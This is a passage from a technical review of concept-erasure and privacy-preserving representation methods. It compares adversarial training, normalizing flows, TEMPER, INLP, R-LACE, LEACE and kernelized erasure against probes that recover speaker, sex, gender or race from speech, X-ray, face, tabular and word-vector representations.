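Voice assistants usually send recordings to a server, which can use them to identify the speaker as well as transcribe the words. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019), in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, studied a design in which an encoder on the user's device processes the sound and sends only its output to the server. The server must still be able to turn this output into text, but ideally could not use it to identify the speaker.

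The researchers first trained a speech recogniser on about 960 hours of recordings from the LibriSpeech corpus. They then trained a speaker discriminator on the encoder's output for 15 passes through a smaller set, 97 hours of speech from 251 people, so that it would already be strong when adversarial training began. The adversarial training used a gradient reversal layer and ran for 15 passes. They set the discriminator's weight α to 0.5 or 2 and compared the results with a run at α = 0.

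Srivastava and colleagues tested the result with two attacks. In closed-set identification, a classifier picks the speaker of a recording from the 251 people in the adversarial training data. They froze the encoder and trained the discriminator for five more passes. The test used two new recordings of each person. Random guessing would be right 0.4 percent of the time.

In open-set verification, the attacker decides whether two recordings come from the same person, using speakers who were not in the training data. This test used 29 such speakers. The attacker had a minute of reference speech from each and compared it with other recordings, in 997 same-speaker pairs and 20,653 different-speaker pairs. The attack used x-vectors, a standard speaker recognition method in which a network condenses each recording into one vector and a statistical model scores how likely two vectors are to share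 a speaker. The attack's score is its equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. A higher rate means better privacy, and 50 percent corresponds to guessing.

All figures in the table are percentages.

| Representation | Word error rate | Identification accuracy | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sound features | – | 93.1 | 5.7 |
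| Encoder, α = 0 | 10.9 | 46.3 | 23.1 |
| Encoder, α = 0.5 | 12.5 | 6.4 | 22.0 |
| Encoder, α = 2 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 19.6 |

Adversarial training cut speaker identification accuracy from 46.3 to 2.5 percent, with a modest increase in transcription errors. But speaker verification became slightly easier. The equal error rate fell for both men and women, although with only 29 speakers the fall could be partly chance. There is no sign that the adversary protected people outside the training set. Ordinary training for speech recognition had done far more to hide them, raising the equal error rate from 5.7 to 23.1 percent without any discriminator.

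Srivastava and colleagues also measured how closely the x-vectors of each speaker's recordings clustered together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The score was 0.14 for the original features and −0.17 after ordinary training. After adversarial training it rose to −0.05 for α = 0.5 and −0.09 for α = 2, which is consistent with easier verification.

The two attacks differ in several ways, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. The identification probe started from the weights of the discriminator that the encoder had just learned to fool, and a network trained from scratch might have done better, as it did on tweets. The encoder only had to make 251 particular speakers hard to tell apart, so it may have suppressed the cues that separate those voices but not those that separate others. The x-vector network was trained on about 1,389 hours of sound, including copies with added noise and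 echo, 14 times as much as the discriminator had. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have been too small or have seen too few speakers, that they may not have tried the right value of α, and that a network trained to identify people is not optimised for verification. They left these possibilities for later experiments.

Verification is the more realistic attack for a company that runs a voice service, because most of its customers will not have been in the encoder's training data. The company also has plenty of recordings to train a probe on.

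### Sex and race in medical and tabular data

Parikh and colleagues used a broader set of probes. On tabular data, they trained logistic regression, gradient-boosted decision trees and three small neural networks on the frozen representations. On chest X-rays, they added a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. They report the highest AUROC that any of these probes reached.

Probes could still recover the patient's sex from Parikh and colleagues' domain-adversarial X-ray models with an AUROC of about 0.95, though the models' decisions gave little hint of this. For detecting edema (fluid in the lungs), the share of positive predictions differed between the sexes by only 6.9 percentage points, and error rates differed by 3.3 points. A developer who looked only at such fairness measures might have concluded that the network had discarded the patient's sex. Parikh and colleagues add that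 these gaps can shrink simply because the model gets worse at diagnosis. They see the remaining leakage as support for Cerrato and colleagues, and it also fits the audit of age predictors.

Parikh and colleagues ran an exploratory single-seed study of 51 configurations on the edema task, in which nonlinear probes recovered information that linear probes missed. The clearest case was LEACE applied to random nonlinear features of the vectors, where linear probes scored close to chance but the best probe reached an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.91. With LEACE alone, the best probe reached 0.96, the same as with no erasure. Parikh and colleagues caution that these figures come from their own implementations and do not reflect general limits of the methods.

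The same study found a different weakness in an encoder that adds random noise to its output. The encoder met the study's criterion for removing sex when each X-ray yielded one noisy vector, with the best probe's AUROC between 0.50 and 0.54. It failed when tested on the average vector, or on several vectors from the same X-ray. Averaging 100 noisy vectors shrinks the noise to a tenth, so an attacker who can submit an image repeatedly can undo much of the protection.

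Several other methods also brought the probes close to chance, but with drawbacks. Obliviator, which minimises HSIC, lowered the AUROC for sex to between 0.50 and 0.51, but the AUROC for edema dropped from 0.84 to about 0.75. Training penalties based on HSIC and MMD met the criterion only when the representation had just two dimensions. Releasing only a risk score instead of a vector worked better. One version gave an AUROC of 0.51 for sex and about 0.83 for edema, and it withstood repeated releases. The network behind the score was unchanged, so this method does not protect against anyone with access to the internal vectors.

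### Results with normalizing flows

Parikh and colleagues got their main results with fair normalizing flows, which use a separate invertible encoder for each group. The table gives AUROCs before and after the strongest alignment they tested, averaged over three seeds. The data for these results excluded half the positive examples from the group with fewer positives.

| Data and concept | Best probe before | Best probe after | Task before | Task after |
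|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays for edema, sex | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| X-rays for enlarged heart, sex | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Adult census, sex | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Dutch census, sex | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Communities and Crime, racial composition | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Taiwan credit, sex | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| COMPAS reoffending data, race | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

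On X-rays, the flows removed much more information about sex than domain-adversarial training had, and diagnostic performance hardly fell. This may be partly because the label differed less between the sexes than in the Dutch data. In the edema test set, 21 percent of women's images and 31 percent of men's were positive, while in the Dutch training data, 20 percent of women and 62 percent of men held the high-level occupations that the model had to predict. Removal was also less complete on the X-rays, where sex could still be predicted with an AUROC of 0.62, well above chance.

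For the tabular data, the low scores are unlikely to be the fault of weak probes. The flows come with an estimate T of the total variation distance between the groups, computed from estimated densities. At any threshold on a probe's score, the share of one group above the threshold can exceed the share of the other by at most T. The area under the resulting curve is therefore at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}+T-\tfrac{1}{2}T^2$$

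On the Adult data T was 0.096, so no probe could exceed an AUROC of 0.59, and the best one reached 0.58. On the Dutch data the limit was 0.523 and the best probe reached 0.52. If the density estimates are accurate, the best probes recovered almost all the information that any probe could. The other audits described here have no comparable limit.

These low scores apply to an attacker who has only the vector. On the Dutch data, Parikh and colleagues also trained probes on people with the same task label. The best probe's AUROC for sex within these groups was 0.77 before alignment and 0.79 after. An attacker who knows whether a person has a high-level occupation can therefore infer their sex from the vector about as well after alignment as before.

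For example, suppose an encoder outputs either "high" or "low", and 20 percent of women and 60 percent of men have the positive label. The encoder gives "high" to 40 percent of each group. It could do this by giving "high" to every positive woman, a quarter of negative women, two thirds of positive men and no negative men. The output alone then doesn't help predict a person's sex, but among people with the negative label, everyone with a "high" output is a woman. The encoder has hidden the difference in base rates by treating men and women with the same label differently.

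### When the prevalence changes

This kind of invariance can also break when the share of positive labels changes. Suppose the share of women with the positive label rises from 20 to 40 percent and nothing else changes, including the encoder. All positive women and a quarter of the negative ones still get "high", so 55 percent of women now get "high", compared with 40 percent of men, as before. A probe that predicts "woman" for "high" and "man" for "low" now has a balanced accuracy of 57.5 percent, although no probe could beat chance before.

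Parikh and colleagues prove the general result. Let π be the share of positive labels in group a in the new population. For a fixed encoder, the distribution of representations Z in that group is

$$Q(Z\mid a)=\pi_a P(Z\mid Y=1,a)+(1-\pi_a)P(Z\mid Y=0,a)$$

Here P is the old population, and the proof assumes that the inputs within each combination of group and label are distributed as before. If the encoder made the groups' overall distributions equal by having differences within labels cancel out, those differences no longer cancel when π changes.

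Class-conditional invariance is a weaker target that requires the representation to be independent of the group only among people with the same label. It does not depend on the shares π, so it continues to hold however they change, but the representation can still reveal the group through the label.

To test the result, Parikh and colleagues trained models on tabular data in which positive labels were equally common in both groups, then evaluated them on data with increasingly unequal prevalence. With flows that aligned the overall distributions, the gap between the groups in positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional flows, the gap in error rates hardly changed, from 0.05 to 0.03, but the gap in positive predictions grew from 0.01 to 0.32.

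They did not retrain probes on the shifted data, but the model's own decision can be used to predict the group. With a gap of 0.19, it does so with a balanced accuracy of 59.5 percent, up from 51 percent before the shift, and a trained probe could do better.

These shifts came from removing examples, so the distribution within each group and label stayed the same by construction. A real change in how common a disease is may also change how it looks, for example if doctors start to diagnose milder cases. Class-conditional invariance could then fail too. A hospital that relies on an audit from elsewhere would have to know that its patients resemble those in the audit, both in how common the disease is and in how it looks.

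### Gender and ethnicity in face recognition

The final method of Öztürk and colleagues, also called TEMPER, hides gender or ethnicity by linearly mapping each 512-dimensional face vector to a shorter one.

Their four types of probe are a neural network with four hidden layers of 1,024 units, logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour classifier that takes a vote among the 1, 11 or 51 most similar labelled vectors, and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. They trained the probes on VGGFace2, which has about 3.1 million labelled images of 8,631 people. They tested them on different people from other datasets, using 33,584 images from IJB-C for gender and 38,676 from RFW for four ethnic groups. Chance level is 50 percent for gender and 25 percent for ethnicity.

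The table shows balanced accuracy for gender. The original and LEACE vectors have 512 dimensions, the nonlinear encoder's vectors have 480, and all the others have 42.

| Vectors | Linear probe | Neural network | Best of all four families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| LEACE | 48.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| 42 principal components | 53.9 | 68.2 | 70.7 |
| Nonlinear encoder, adversarially trained | 50.8 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
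| TEMPER from a random start | 49.5 | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| TEMPER | 50.1 | 51.7 | 51.7 |

A linear probe would have scored about the same on LEACE and the last three methods. The neural network separates LEACE and the randomly started version of TEMPER from the rest, but it scored exactly at chance on the nonlinear encoder, where the nearest-neighbour probe reached 64.3 percent. Theory predicts this kind of failure for nearest-neighbour probes. That encoder had no practical use because its vectors had lost nearly all their ability to identify people.

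No family of probes was reliably the strongest. In 196 settings of earlier methods, the neural network detected the most leakage in 127 and the kernel machine in 46. Linear probes detected the most in 14 of the 41 settings where TEMPER was trained with heavy adversarial weights. A linear probe may beat a large network in those settings because the network memorises its training data.

A probe of any family can also fail because it was trained badly. One variant of the method produced vectors that all pointed in nearly the same direction. When Öztürk and colleagues trained a deep network on these vectors without rescaling them or weighting the two genders equally, it labelled every test image as male, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 50.0 percent. With rescaled inputs and equal weights, their usual network reached 70.4 percent on the same vectors. The first network did no better than guessing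 the majority class on its training data, so checking its training accuracy would have exposed the problem.

Taking the best of many probes has the opposite problem, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be above chance even when the vectors contain no information about the label. Öztürk and colleagues estimated this effect by repeatedly shuffling the labels between people. For gender, in every setting they checked, the best score exceeded 51.4 percent in at most 2.5 percent of the shuffles. They treat scores up to 52.5 percent as near chance.

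Their comparison with simpler methods shows that more than 80 percent of the reduction came from shortening the vectors, not from adversarial training. Keeping only the first 22 principal components, which requires no gender labels, lowered the best probe's accuracy from 96.0 to 58.4 percent, while TEMPER with 22 dimensions lowered it to 52.2 percent. Both matched about 82 percent of image pairs of the same person at a threshold that accepts one in a thousand pairs of different people, compared with 97.6 percent for the original vectors. Without such a comparison, auditors can wrongly attribute the effect of compression to adversarial training.

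Two earlier methods that train against gender classifiers did far worse. One never brought the best probe's accuracy below 92 percent. The other, which retrains an ensemble of discriminators one at a time, lowered it to 91.0 percent at best, counting only settings that could still recognise at least a few faces.

### Probes trained on other people's data

All these probes were trained on VGGFace2 and tested on other datasets, which may have lowered their accuracy. Öztürk and colleagues therefore split each test set into two halves with no people in common, trained new probes on one half and tested them on the other. For gender, leakage from the 42-dimensional TEMPER vectors in the table rose from 51.7 to 53.6 percent, just above the near-chance limit, while a 22-dimensional version stayed below it.

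Ethnicity leaked more. Every version of TEMPER tested in this way exceeded the near-chance limit of 27.5 percent, with the lowest at 28.7 percent. For one version, accuracy rose from 36.2 to 53.4 percent. The original VGGFace2 probes had given similar figures for that version on two datasets, 36.2 percent on RFW and 37.0 percent on IJB-C, but both were far too low.

Barrett and colleagues had also applied their tweet probes to other texts without retraining them. The face results show that a probe can transfer poorly even when the new data contain much of the information.

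No version of TEMPER can prevent an attack that matches a new vector to a labelled vector the attacker already has of the same person. The match reveals the new vector's label because each person's recorded gender is the same in all their images in these datasets. With the 42-dimensional TEMPER vectors, such a match succeeds for 81 percent of image pairs at the threshold described above. The neural network probe shows the same effect. It was right for 88.7 percent of images of the people it was trained on, but its balanced accuracy was 51.7 percent for everyone else. Öztürk and colleagues prove that a vector from which the person can always be identified cannot be independent of gender. Their near-chance results therefore apply only to people for whom the attacker has no labelled vector.

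## Tests of concept erasure on classifiers outside the family it was trained against

When a probe recovers the concept from an adversarially trained encoder, either training stopped too early or the discriminator's family was too small, and it is often hard to tell which. Erasure against linear classifiers is easier to judge, because LEACE achieves linear guardedness exactly. Most tests of such erasers date from 2020 to 2023 and use older word vectors and language models. But nonlinear probes also recovered the concept after LEACE in the 2026 audits of face vectors and X-rays, so newer encoders seem to behave the same way.

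### Linear erasure step by step

Suppose each person's vector has two coordinates. The sign of the first gives their profession, nurse or surgeon, and the sign of the second gives their gender. Most women are nurses and most men are surgeons. The table shows where each group starts and where two erasers move it.

| Group | Original | After one round of INLP | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, 80% of women | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) |
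| Surgeons, 20% of women | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) | (−1.6, 1.6) |
| Surgeons, 80% of men | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−0.4, 0.4) |
| Nurses, 20% of men | (1, −3) | (2, −2) | (1.6, −1.6) |

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes the part of every vector that the classifier used. For a classifier with weight vector w, this means

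$$x\leftarrow x-\frac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

INLP then trains a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeats the step until no classifier beats guessing. In the example, the classifier whose boundary lies furthest from the nearest points has w = (1, 1). After the first projection, a new classifier can still separate female surgeons from male nurses. The second projection removes the direction that classifier uses, which leaves every vector at the origin and erases profession along with gender.

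The method in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, R-LACE, instead looks for a single projection P that defeats the best linear predictor:

$$\min_\theta\max_P\sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\theta^\top P x_n\right)$$

Here y is the concept, ℓ is the predictor's loss, and P removes a fixed number of directions. An average of two projections is usually not a projection, which makes it hard to improve P in small steps. R-LACE therefore lets P range over all such averages, a set called the Fantope, and moves P back to the nearest point in that set after each gradient step for P.

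The theorem behind *LEACE* makes this search unnecessary for linear guardedness. It has a short proof. Take any linear predictor b + w·x and any convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss in a group z is at least the loss at the group's average score:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(b+w\cdot x,z)\mid z\right]\ge \ell(b+w\cdot\mu_z,z)$$

If all groups have the same mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss of always predicting b + w·μ, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant. For the converse, suppose a constant is optimal for logistic regression with two groups, where group 1 is a fraction π of the data. At that constant, the gradient with respect to w is π(μ − μ₁), where μ₁ is the mean of group 1. The gradient is zero at an optimum, so μ₁ equals μ, and the other group's mean does too.

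An affine eraser therefore only has to remove the difference between the group means, δ, which is a single direction when there are two groups. INLP usually needs more rounds because a classifier's weight vector need not point along δ. In the example, δ is (1.2, 2.8). For two groups, the LEACE formula becomes

$$r(x)=x-\delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix of all the vectors together. The fraction measures how far x lies along the direction that best separates the groups, and the formula moves x back along δ by that amount. Both genders in the example end up with a mean of zero, and the first coordinate still gives everyone's profession correctly.

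*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* compared INLP and R-LACE on the Bias in Bios biographies. It used 300-dimensional compressed vectors from BERT, a pre-trained language model. The table shows the accuracy of linear classifiers in percent. Chance is 53.5 for gender and 30.0 for profession.

| Eraser | Directions removed | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 |
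| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| R-LACE | 100 | 52.8 | 77.3 |

Removing one well-chosen direction was enough, as the theorem implies. Projecting out the difference between the group means also works. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on word vectors labelled feminine, masculine or neutral, and one projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100 to 34.2 percent. Choosing directions well spares more dimensions when a concept has many values. To erase 18 parts of speech from BERT's vectors, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 and still left linear classifiers above chance.

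*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* also fine-tuned BERT with gradient reversal, once with a linear discriminator and once with a neural network. Both discriminators' accuracy fell to near chance during training, yet new classifiers predicted gender with over 99 percent accuracy. At least the linear discriminator must therefore have been far from optimal.

### Leaks through linear decisions

Linear guardedness does not protect against every linear decision rule. In the example, the rule "woman if the first coordinate is positive" is still right for 80 percent of each gender after LEACE. Logistic regression nevertheless learns a constant, because the 20 percent the rule misclassifies lie four times as far from the boundary as the others. He et al. point out that a linear score can also be informative by AUROC when the class means are equal. The first coordinate in the example has an AUROC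 of 0.64.

The rule is also the profession classifier, so an employer who sees only its output can guess a person's gender with 80 percent accuracy. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* examines when a classifier trained on erased vectors can reveal the concept. If the two groups are equally large and no linear rule predicts the concept with accuracy more than ε above chance, any linear classifier's rates of positive decisions for the two groups differ by at most 2ε. LEACE does not guarantee this condition, because the condition concerns accuracy.

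A classifier with more than two output labels can leak more information. In the earlier dialect example, each dialect lies in two opposite quadrants. A softmax classifier with one weight vector pointing into each quadrant can label every point with its quadrant, and a second classifier given only this label can recover the dialect without error. This is possible because choosing the largest of four scores is nonlinear, even though the boundary between any two labels is a straight line.

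Ravfogel and colleagues applied R-LACE to BERT vectors of biographies and found that linear classifiers choosing between two professions then revealed little about gender. They also trained pairs of classifiers together, so that the first learned to assign labels from which the second could best predict gender. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly. Because these labels were chosen to reveal gender, an ordinary profession classifier won't necessarily leak this much.

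Together, the two classifiers amount to a small neural network with four to eight hidden units. Linear functions cannot approximate this network's decisions well, so the transfer bound allows this leakage even when every linear predictor performs at chance.

### Nonlinear probes after linear erasure

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues tested INLP on 300-dimensional GloVe word vectors. They took the 7,500 words that lie furthest towards "he" on the line between "he" and "she", the 7,500 furthest towards "she", and 7,500 neutral words. A linear classifier at first separated the male and female words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0 percent.

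After R-LACE removed one direction from the same kind of vectors, a similar network and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel both predicted gender with over 90 percent accuracy. The network may have done worse after INLP because 35 rounds of INLP remove much more of each vector than R-LACE does, including some nonlinear traces of gender. However, *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* found that a single mean projection left about as much nonlinear information as INLP, or slightly less.

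A Gaussian-kernel machine scored at chance after INLP, but the network did not. This is another reason not to rely on a single nonlinear probe, since a kernel machine's score depends on the kernel's width and on how strongly training penalises large weights.

These results fit the transfer bound, which allows nonlinear probes to recover gender perfectly after linear erasure, but the theory did not predict accuracies of 85 or 90 percent. If an encoder stored gender only in the class means, linear erasure would remove it completely, but GloVe clearly stores it elsewhere too.

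### Matching covariances as well as means

Quadratic erasure gives the groups the same covariances as well as the same means. The LEACE theorem still applies if each vector is extended with the squares and products of its coordinates. Logistic regression on the extended vectors can do no better than a constant prediction exactly when the groups have the same means and covariances in the original coordinates. Quadratic erasure also protects against probes that use differences in spread or the product of two coordinates, as in the dialect example. If each group is normally distributed, matching the means and covariances makes their distributions identical, so no probe can separate them.

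Equal covariances are harder to achieve than equal means. Let D be the difference between the two groups' covariance matrices, and suppose it has p positive, q negative and n zero eigenvalues. If the same affine map is applied to both groups and makes their covariances equal, its output can have at most n + min(p, q) dimensions. In the dialect example, D has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so one dimension can remain, and dropping either coordinate removes the dialect completely. For two one-dimensional normal groups with standard deviations 1 and 2, no dimensions can remain.

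A map that treats the groups differently can keep more information. Multiplying the first of these normally distributed groups by 1.5 and the second by 0.75 gives them the same distribution without collapsing either. But whoever applies the map must know each person's group, as with fair normalizing flows.

Variances and covariances are also harder to estimate than means. A 768-dimensional BERT vector has 768 means per group but 295,296 distinct variances and covariances, more than the 255,710 biographies in the Bias in Bios training set used for INLP. Small errors in so many estimates can add up to a detectable difference on new data.

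Quadratic erasure would not help in the example of the nurses and surgeons. After LEACE, the first coordinate already has a variance of 0.64 for both genders, and the second coordinate is its negative, so logistic regression on the coordinates, their squares and their product learns a constant. The simple threshold is still right 80 percent of the time, and a probe with three boundaries is always right, because the genders alternate along the line. The genders first differ in the averages of the cubed coordinates.

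### Erasing a concept in a kernel's feature space

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* tried to remove nonlinear information by running the R-LACE game on a kernel's features. A linear predictor on these features, written Φ(x), is a nonlinear predictor on the original vectors. The eraser removes a single direction v from the features:

$$\max_v\min_\theta\sum_n \ell\left(y_n,\langle\theta,P_v\Phi(x_n)\rangle\right)$$

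The feature lists may be infinitely long, but the paper proves that v and θ can be written as weighted sums of the training examples' features without changing the value of any local optimum. The game then depends only on kernel similarities between examples. Computing the objective directly takes on the order of N⁴ operations for N examples, or about 3 × 10¹⁵ for the experiment's 7,350 training words.

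The Nyström approximation makes this computationally feasible. It uses 1,024 words as landmarks and represents every other word by its similarities to them. An eigendecomposition of the landmarks' similarity table turns these similarities into 1,024 coordinates whose inner products approximate the kernel. The ordinary linear game then runs on these coordinates.

In this space, erasure worked almost perfectly. A linear classifier trained on the erased features predicted gender with 50.59 percent accuracy, compared with 50.58 percent for always guessing the larger class.

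The erased features are of little direct use, however, since most applications need ordinary 300-dimensional vectors. The last step therefore trains a network f, with two hidden layers, to produce a vector whose features come close to the erased ones. With P as the projection found by the game, the network minimises

$$\left\|P\Phi(x)-\Phi(f(x))\right\|^2+\left\|(I-P)\Phi(f(x))\right\|^2$$

The first term keeps the new vector's features close to the erased features. The second further penalizes features along the erased direction. The mapping's relative error averaged 1.81 percent.

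A one-dimensional example shows why the last step can undo the erasure. Suppose one group has the values 1 and −1, the other has 2 and −2, and the kernel's features are x and x². The groups have the same mean of x, but their means of x² are 1 and 4, so the game erases x². The erased features of the value 1 are then (1, 0). No nonzero number has a square of zero, so f can't match these features exactly. Minimising the objective maps 1 to 0.50 and 2 to 0.69, and −1 and −2 to −0.50 and −0.69, so the mean of x² still differs between the groups.

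The gap between the groups' squares has shrunk from 3 to 0.23. A probe with the same kernel would need weights 13 times as large to produce the same difference in scores, and the penalty on large weights during training may prevent it from learning them. A probe that can draw a sharp boundary at 0.6 still separates the groups perfectly.

### Testing each eraser against other kernels

The main experiment used GloVe vectors of male- and female-biased words. Before erasure, probes with every kernel predicted gender with over 99 percent accuracy. The erasure step used five types of kernel in various settings, as well as two mixtures of kernels, one with equal weights and one with learned weights.

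The first test used a support vector machine with the same kernel and settings as the eraser. Its accuracy averaged 59 percent for polynomial kernels, 69 for Gaussian, 75 for Laplace, 54 for linear and 49 for sigmoid, where chance is about 50. For a Gaussian kernel exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), accuracy rose with γ, from 49 percent at γ = 0.1 to 68 at γ = 0.15 and 89 at γ = 0.2. A larger γ makes the kernel narrower, which allows sharper boundaries. For cubic polynomial kernels, accuracy also rose with the scale, from 49 percent at the smallest to about 90 at the largest.

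In the second test, the probes had fixed settings that differed from the erasers' settings. The paper also added a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the erasers' settings.

| Erased with | Polynomial | Gaussian | Laplace | Linear | Sigmoid | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 98 | 96 | 93 | 55 | 49 | 97 |
| Gaussian | 98 | 96 | 93 | 59 | 49 | 97 |
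| Laplace | 98 | 96 | 94 | 61 | 49 | 97 |
| Linear | 98 | 96 | 93 | 54 | 49 | 97 |
| Sigmoid | 98 | 93 | 89 | 65 | 49 | 97 |
| Learned mixture | 98 | 96 | 94 | 57 | 49 | 97 |
| Equal mixture | 98 | 96 | 94 | 58 | 49 | 97 |

How much of the concept a probe could recover after erasure depended almost entirely on which probe was used. Erasure with a nonlinear kernel protected hardly any better than linear erasure. Mixing kernels did not help, even though a mixture contains the features of every kernel in it.

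The sigmoid probe's chance-level scores are weak evidence of protection. Its kernel was tanh(0.01 x·x′), which for vectors of about unit length is nearly the linear kernel divided by 100. Scaling a kernel down makes regularisation penalise large scores much more heavily, so the sigmoid probe was probably just a weaker version of the linear probe, which did detect gender.

A probe using the equal mixture also scored only 49 to 64 percent, while one using the learned mixture scored 97 or 98 percent. The equal mixture was probably badly scaled too, since some of the kernels it combined scored over 90 percent on their own.

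Erasure did better on less demanding tests. One measures whether men's names lie closer than women's names to scientific terms as opposed to artistic ones. Its score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74 after erasure, whichever kernel the eraser used. The vectors also stayed useful. Judgements of word similarity were almost unchanged, and in a separate test on biographies, erasure with a Gaussian kernel lowered profession accuracy from 76.9 to 74.2 percent. However, a small network could still predict gender from the vectors almost without error.

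### Why a Gaussian kernel did not protect against every probe

If two groups have exactly the same average features under a Gaussian kernel, no probe can separate them, because Gaussian kernels are characteristic. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* does not contradict this, because those averages still differed in its final vectors.

The Nyström step replaces an infinite list of features with 1,024 coordinates. Removing one direction from these coordinates equalises only the group means, so a probe that is nonlinear in the remaining coordinates may still separate the groups. The network f also reproduces the erased features imperfectly when it maps them back to ordinary vectors.

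If the average features were equal, a Gaussian-kernel probe trained with a convex loss could not beat a constant prediction. The matching probe at γ = 0.2 was right 89 percent of the time, so the averages were not equal. At γ = 0.1, the matching probe scored at chance, but a Gaussian probe with γ = 0.3 still reached 96 percent on the same vectors. Both probes would have failed if the averages had been exactly equal at γ = 0.1.

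Results with polynomial kernels also show that the erasure was incomplete, and this argument does not rely on characteristic kernels. A cubic kernel (γx·x′ + α)³ with positive γ and α can represent every polynomial of degree three or less. Changing γ or α only changes how large the weights have to be, so the cubic probe with γ = 0.5 belongs to the same family of functions as the cubic eraser with γ = 0.05. A probe with the eraser's settings scored 49 percent, while the probe with γ = 0.5 scored 98 percent. Exact guardedness would have protected against both. The first probe most likely failed because its training penalised large weights. For a purely cubic function, the penalty is 1,000 times as high at γ = 0.05 as at γ = 0.5.

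We would also expect this from the transfer bound, which multiplies the gap remaining after erasure by the total weight a new probe needs. In the grid, all the Gaussian, Laplace and polynomial probes had a larger γ than any eraser of the same type, so they could draw sharp boundaries at a lower penalty and needed only a small remaining gap.

*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect against general nonlinear probes without damaging the vectors, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. The grid's results are consistent with this, but they cover only one way of mapping the features back, on one set of word vectors.

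### When the probe that guides erasure learns the wrong features

INLP and adversarial training both use a classifier to locate the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier can rely on features of the main task even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

The example of the nurses and surgeons shows how this happens. A gender classifier that uses only the second coordinate makes no mistakes, and the nearest points are 1 unit from its boundary. The classifier with weights (1, 1) also makes no mistakes, and every point is 1.41 units from its boundary. Maximum-margin training therefore selects the second classifier, which gives profession as much weight as gender. Logistic regression moves towards the same solution if it trains for long enough on separable data.

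Only the points nearest to the boundary matter here. In the example, these are the female nurses and male surgeons, whose gender can also be predicted from their profession. The classifier would therefore use profession even if each gender had equally many nurses and surgeons. Kumar and colleagues' theorem assumes that the concept and the task have separate features, and that the task features separate the concept labels of the points nearest to the boundary. Under these conditions, INLP projects out a mixture of concept and task features. Further rounds cannot restore what was removed, and enough of them can shrink every vector to zero.

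To test this, Kumar and colleagues began with classifiers trained on data where the concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. Ideal erasure would have left their accuracy unchanged. The tasks included detecting contradictions between sentences, with the presence of negation words as the concept, and two tasks on tweets, with gender and dialect as the concepts. Kumar and colleagues varied how strongly the task and concept were correlated in the data for INLP.

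With any correlation between task and concept labels, repeated rounds of INLP reduced the contradiction classifier to random guessing and the tweet classifiers to below 60 percent accuracy. In a synthetic task, accuracy fell sooner when the correlation was stronger. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because INLP had already made the classifier depend on the concept by the time accuracy began to drop. At that point, with the labels agreeing for 80 percent of the examples, changing only the concept in a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, whereas the original classifier had hardly reacted to such changes. Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier fixed in these runs, so some of the damage may come from a mismatch between it and the projected vectors.

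Adversarial training did not reliably stop classifiers from using the concept either. Kumar and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier lost on examples that broke the usual correlation, compared with a classifier that did not use the concept. Adversarial training reduced but did not eliminate this loss for contradiction detection, and made no significant difference on the tweets. It even made some classifiers that had not used the concept start using it. In theory, this can happen because an encoder that keeps some of the concept can fool the discriminator as well as one that removes it, while giving the task classifier a larger margin.

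How serious this is depends on the purpose of erasure. Kumar and colleagues want to remove only features that the concept itself causes, which is a sensible goal for fairness or for studying how a model works. But if profession predicts gender, an attacker can use it to infer gender, so erasure for privacy has to remove that information too. LEACE avoids the unreliable probe by working from the group means, but it still changes task features that correlate with the concept, because they contribute to the difference in means. A variant called SPLINCE equalises the means while keeping the vectors' covariance with the task label.

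In the contradiction task, adversarial training lowered the probe's accuracy only to about the accuracy of predicting the concept from the task label alone. The probe could reach that accuracy whether or not any of the concept's own features remain.

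## Tests of erasure methods that aim at statistical independence

Akbari and colleagues point out that a kernel eraser hides a concept only from linear classifiers that use one fixed set of nonlinear features, so probes with other kernels could still recover gender. To hide the concept from every probe, the representation must be statistically independent of it. Newer methods therefore change the representation until some measure of its dependence on the concept is close to zero.

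### From spreading groups out to matching their distributions

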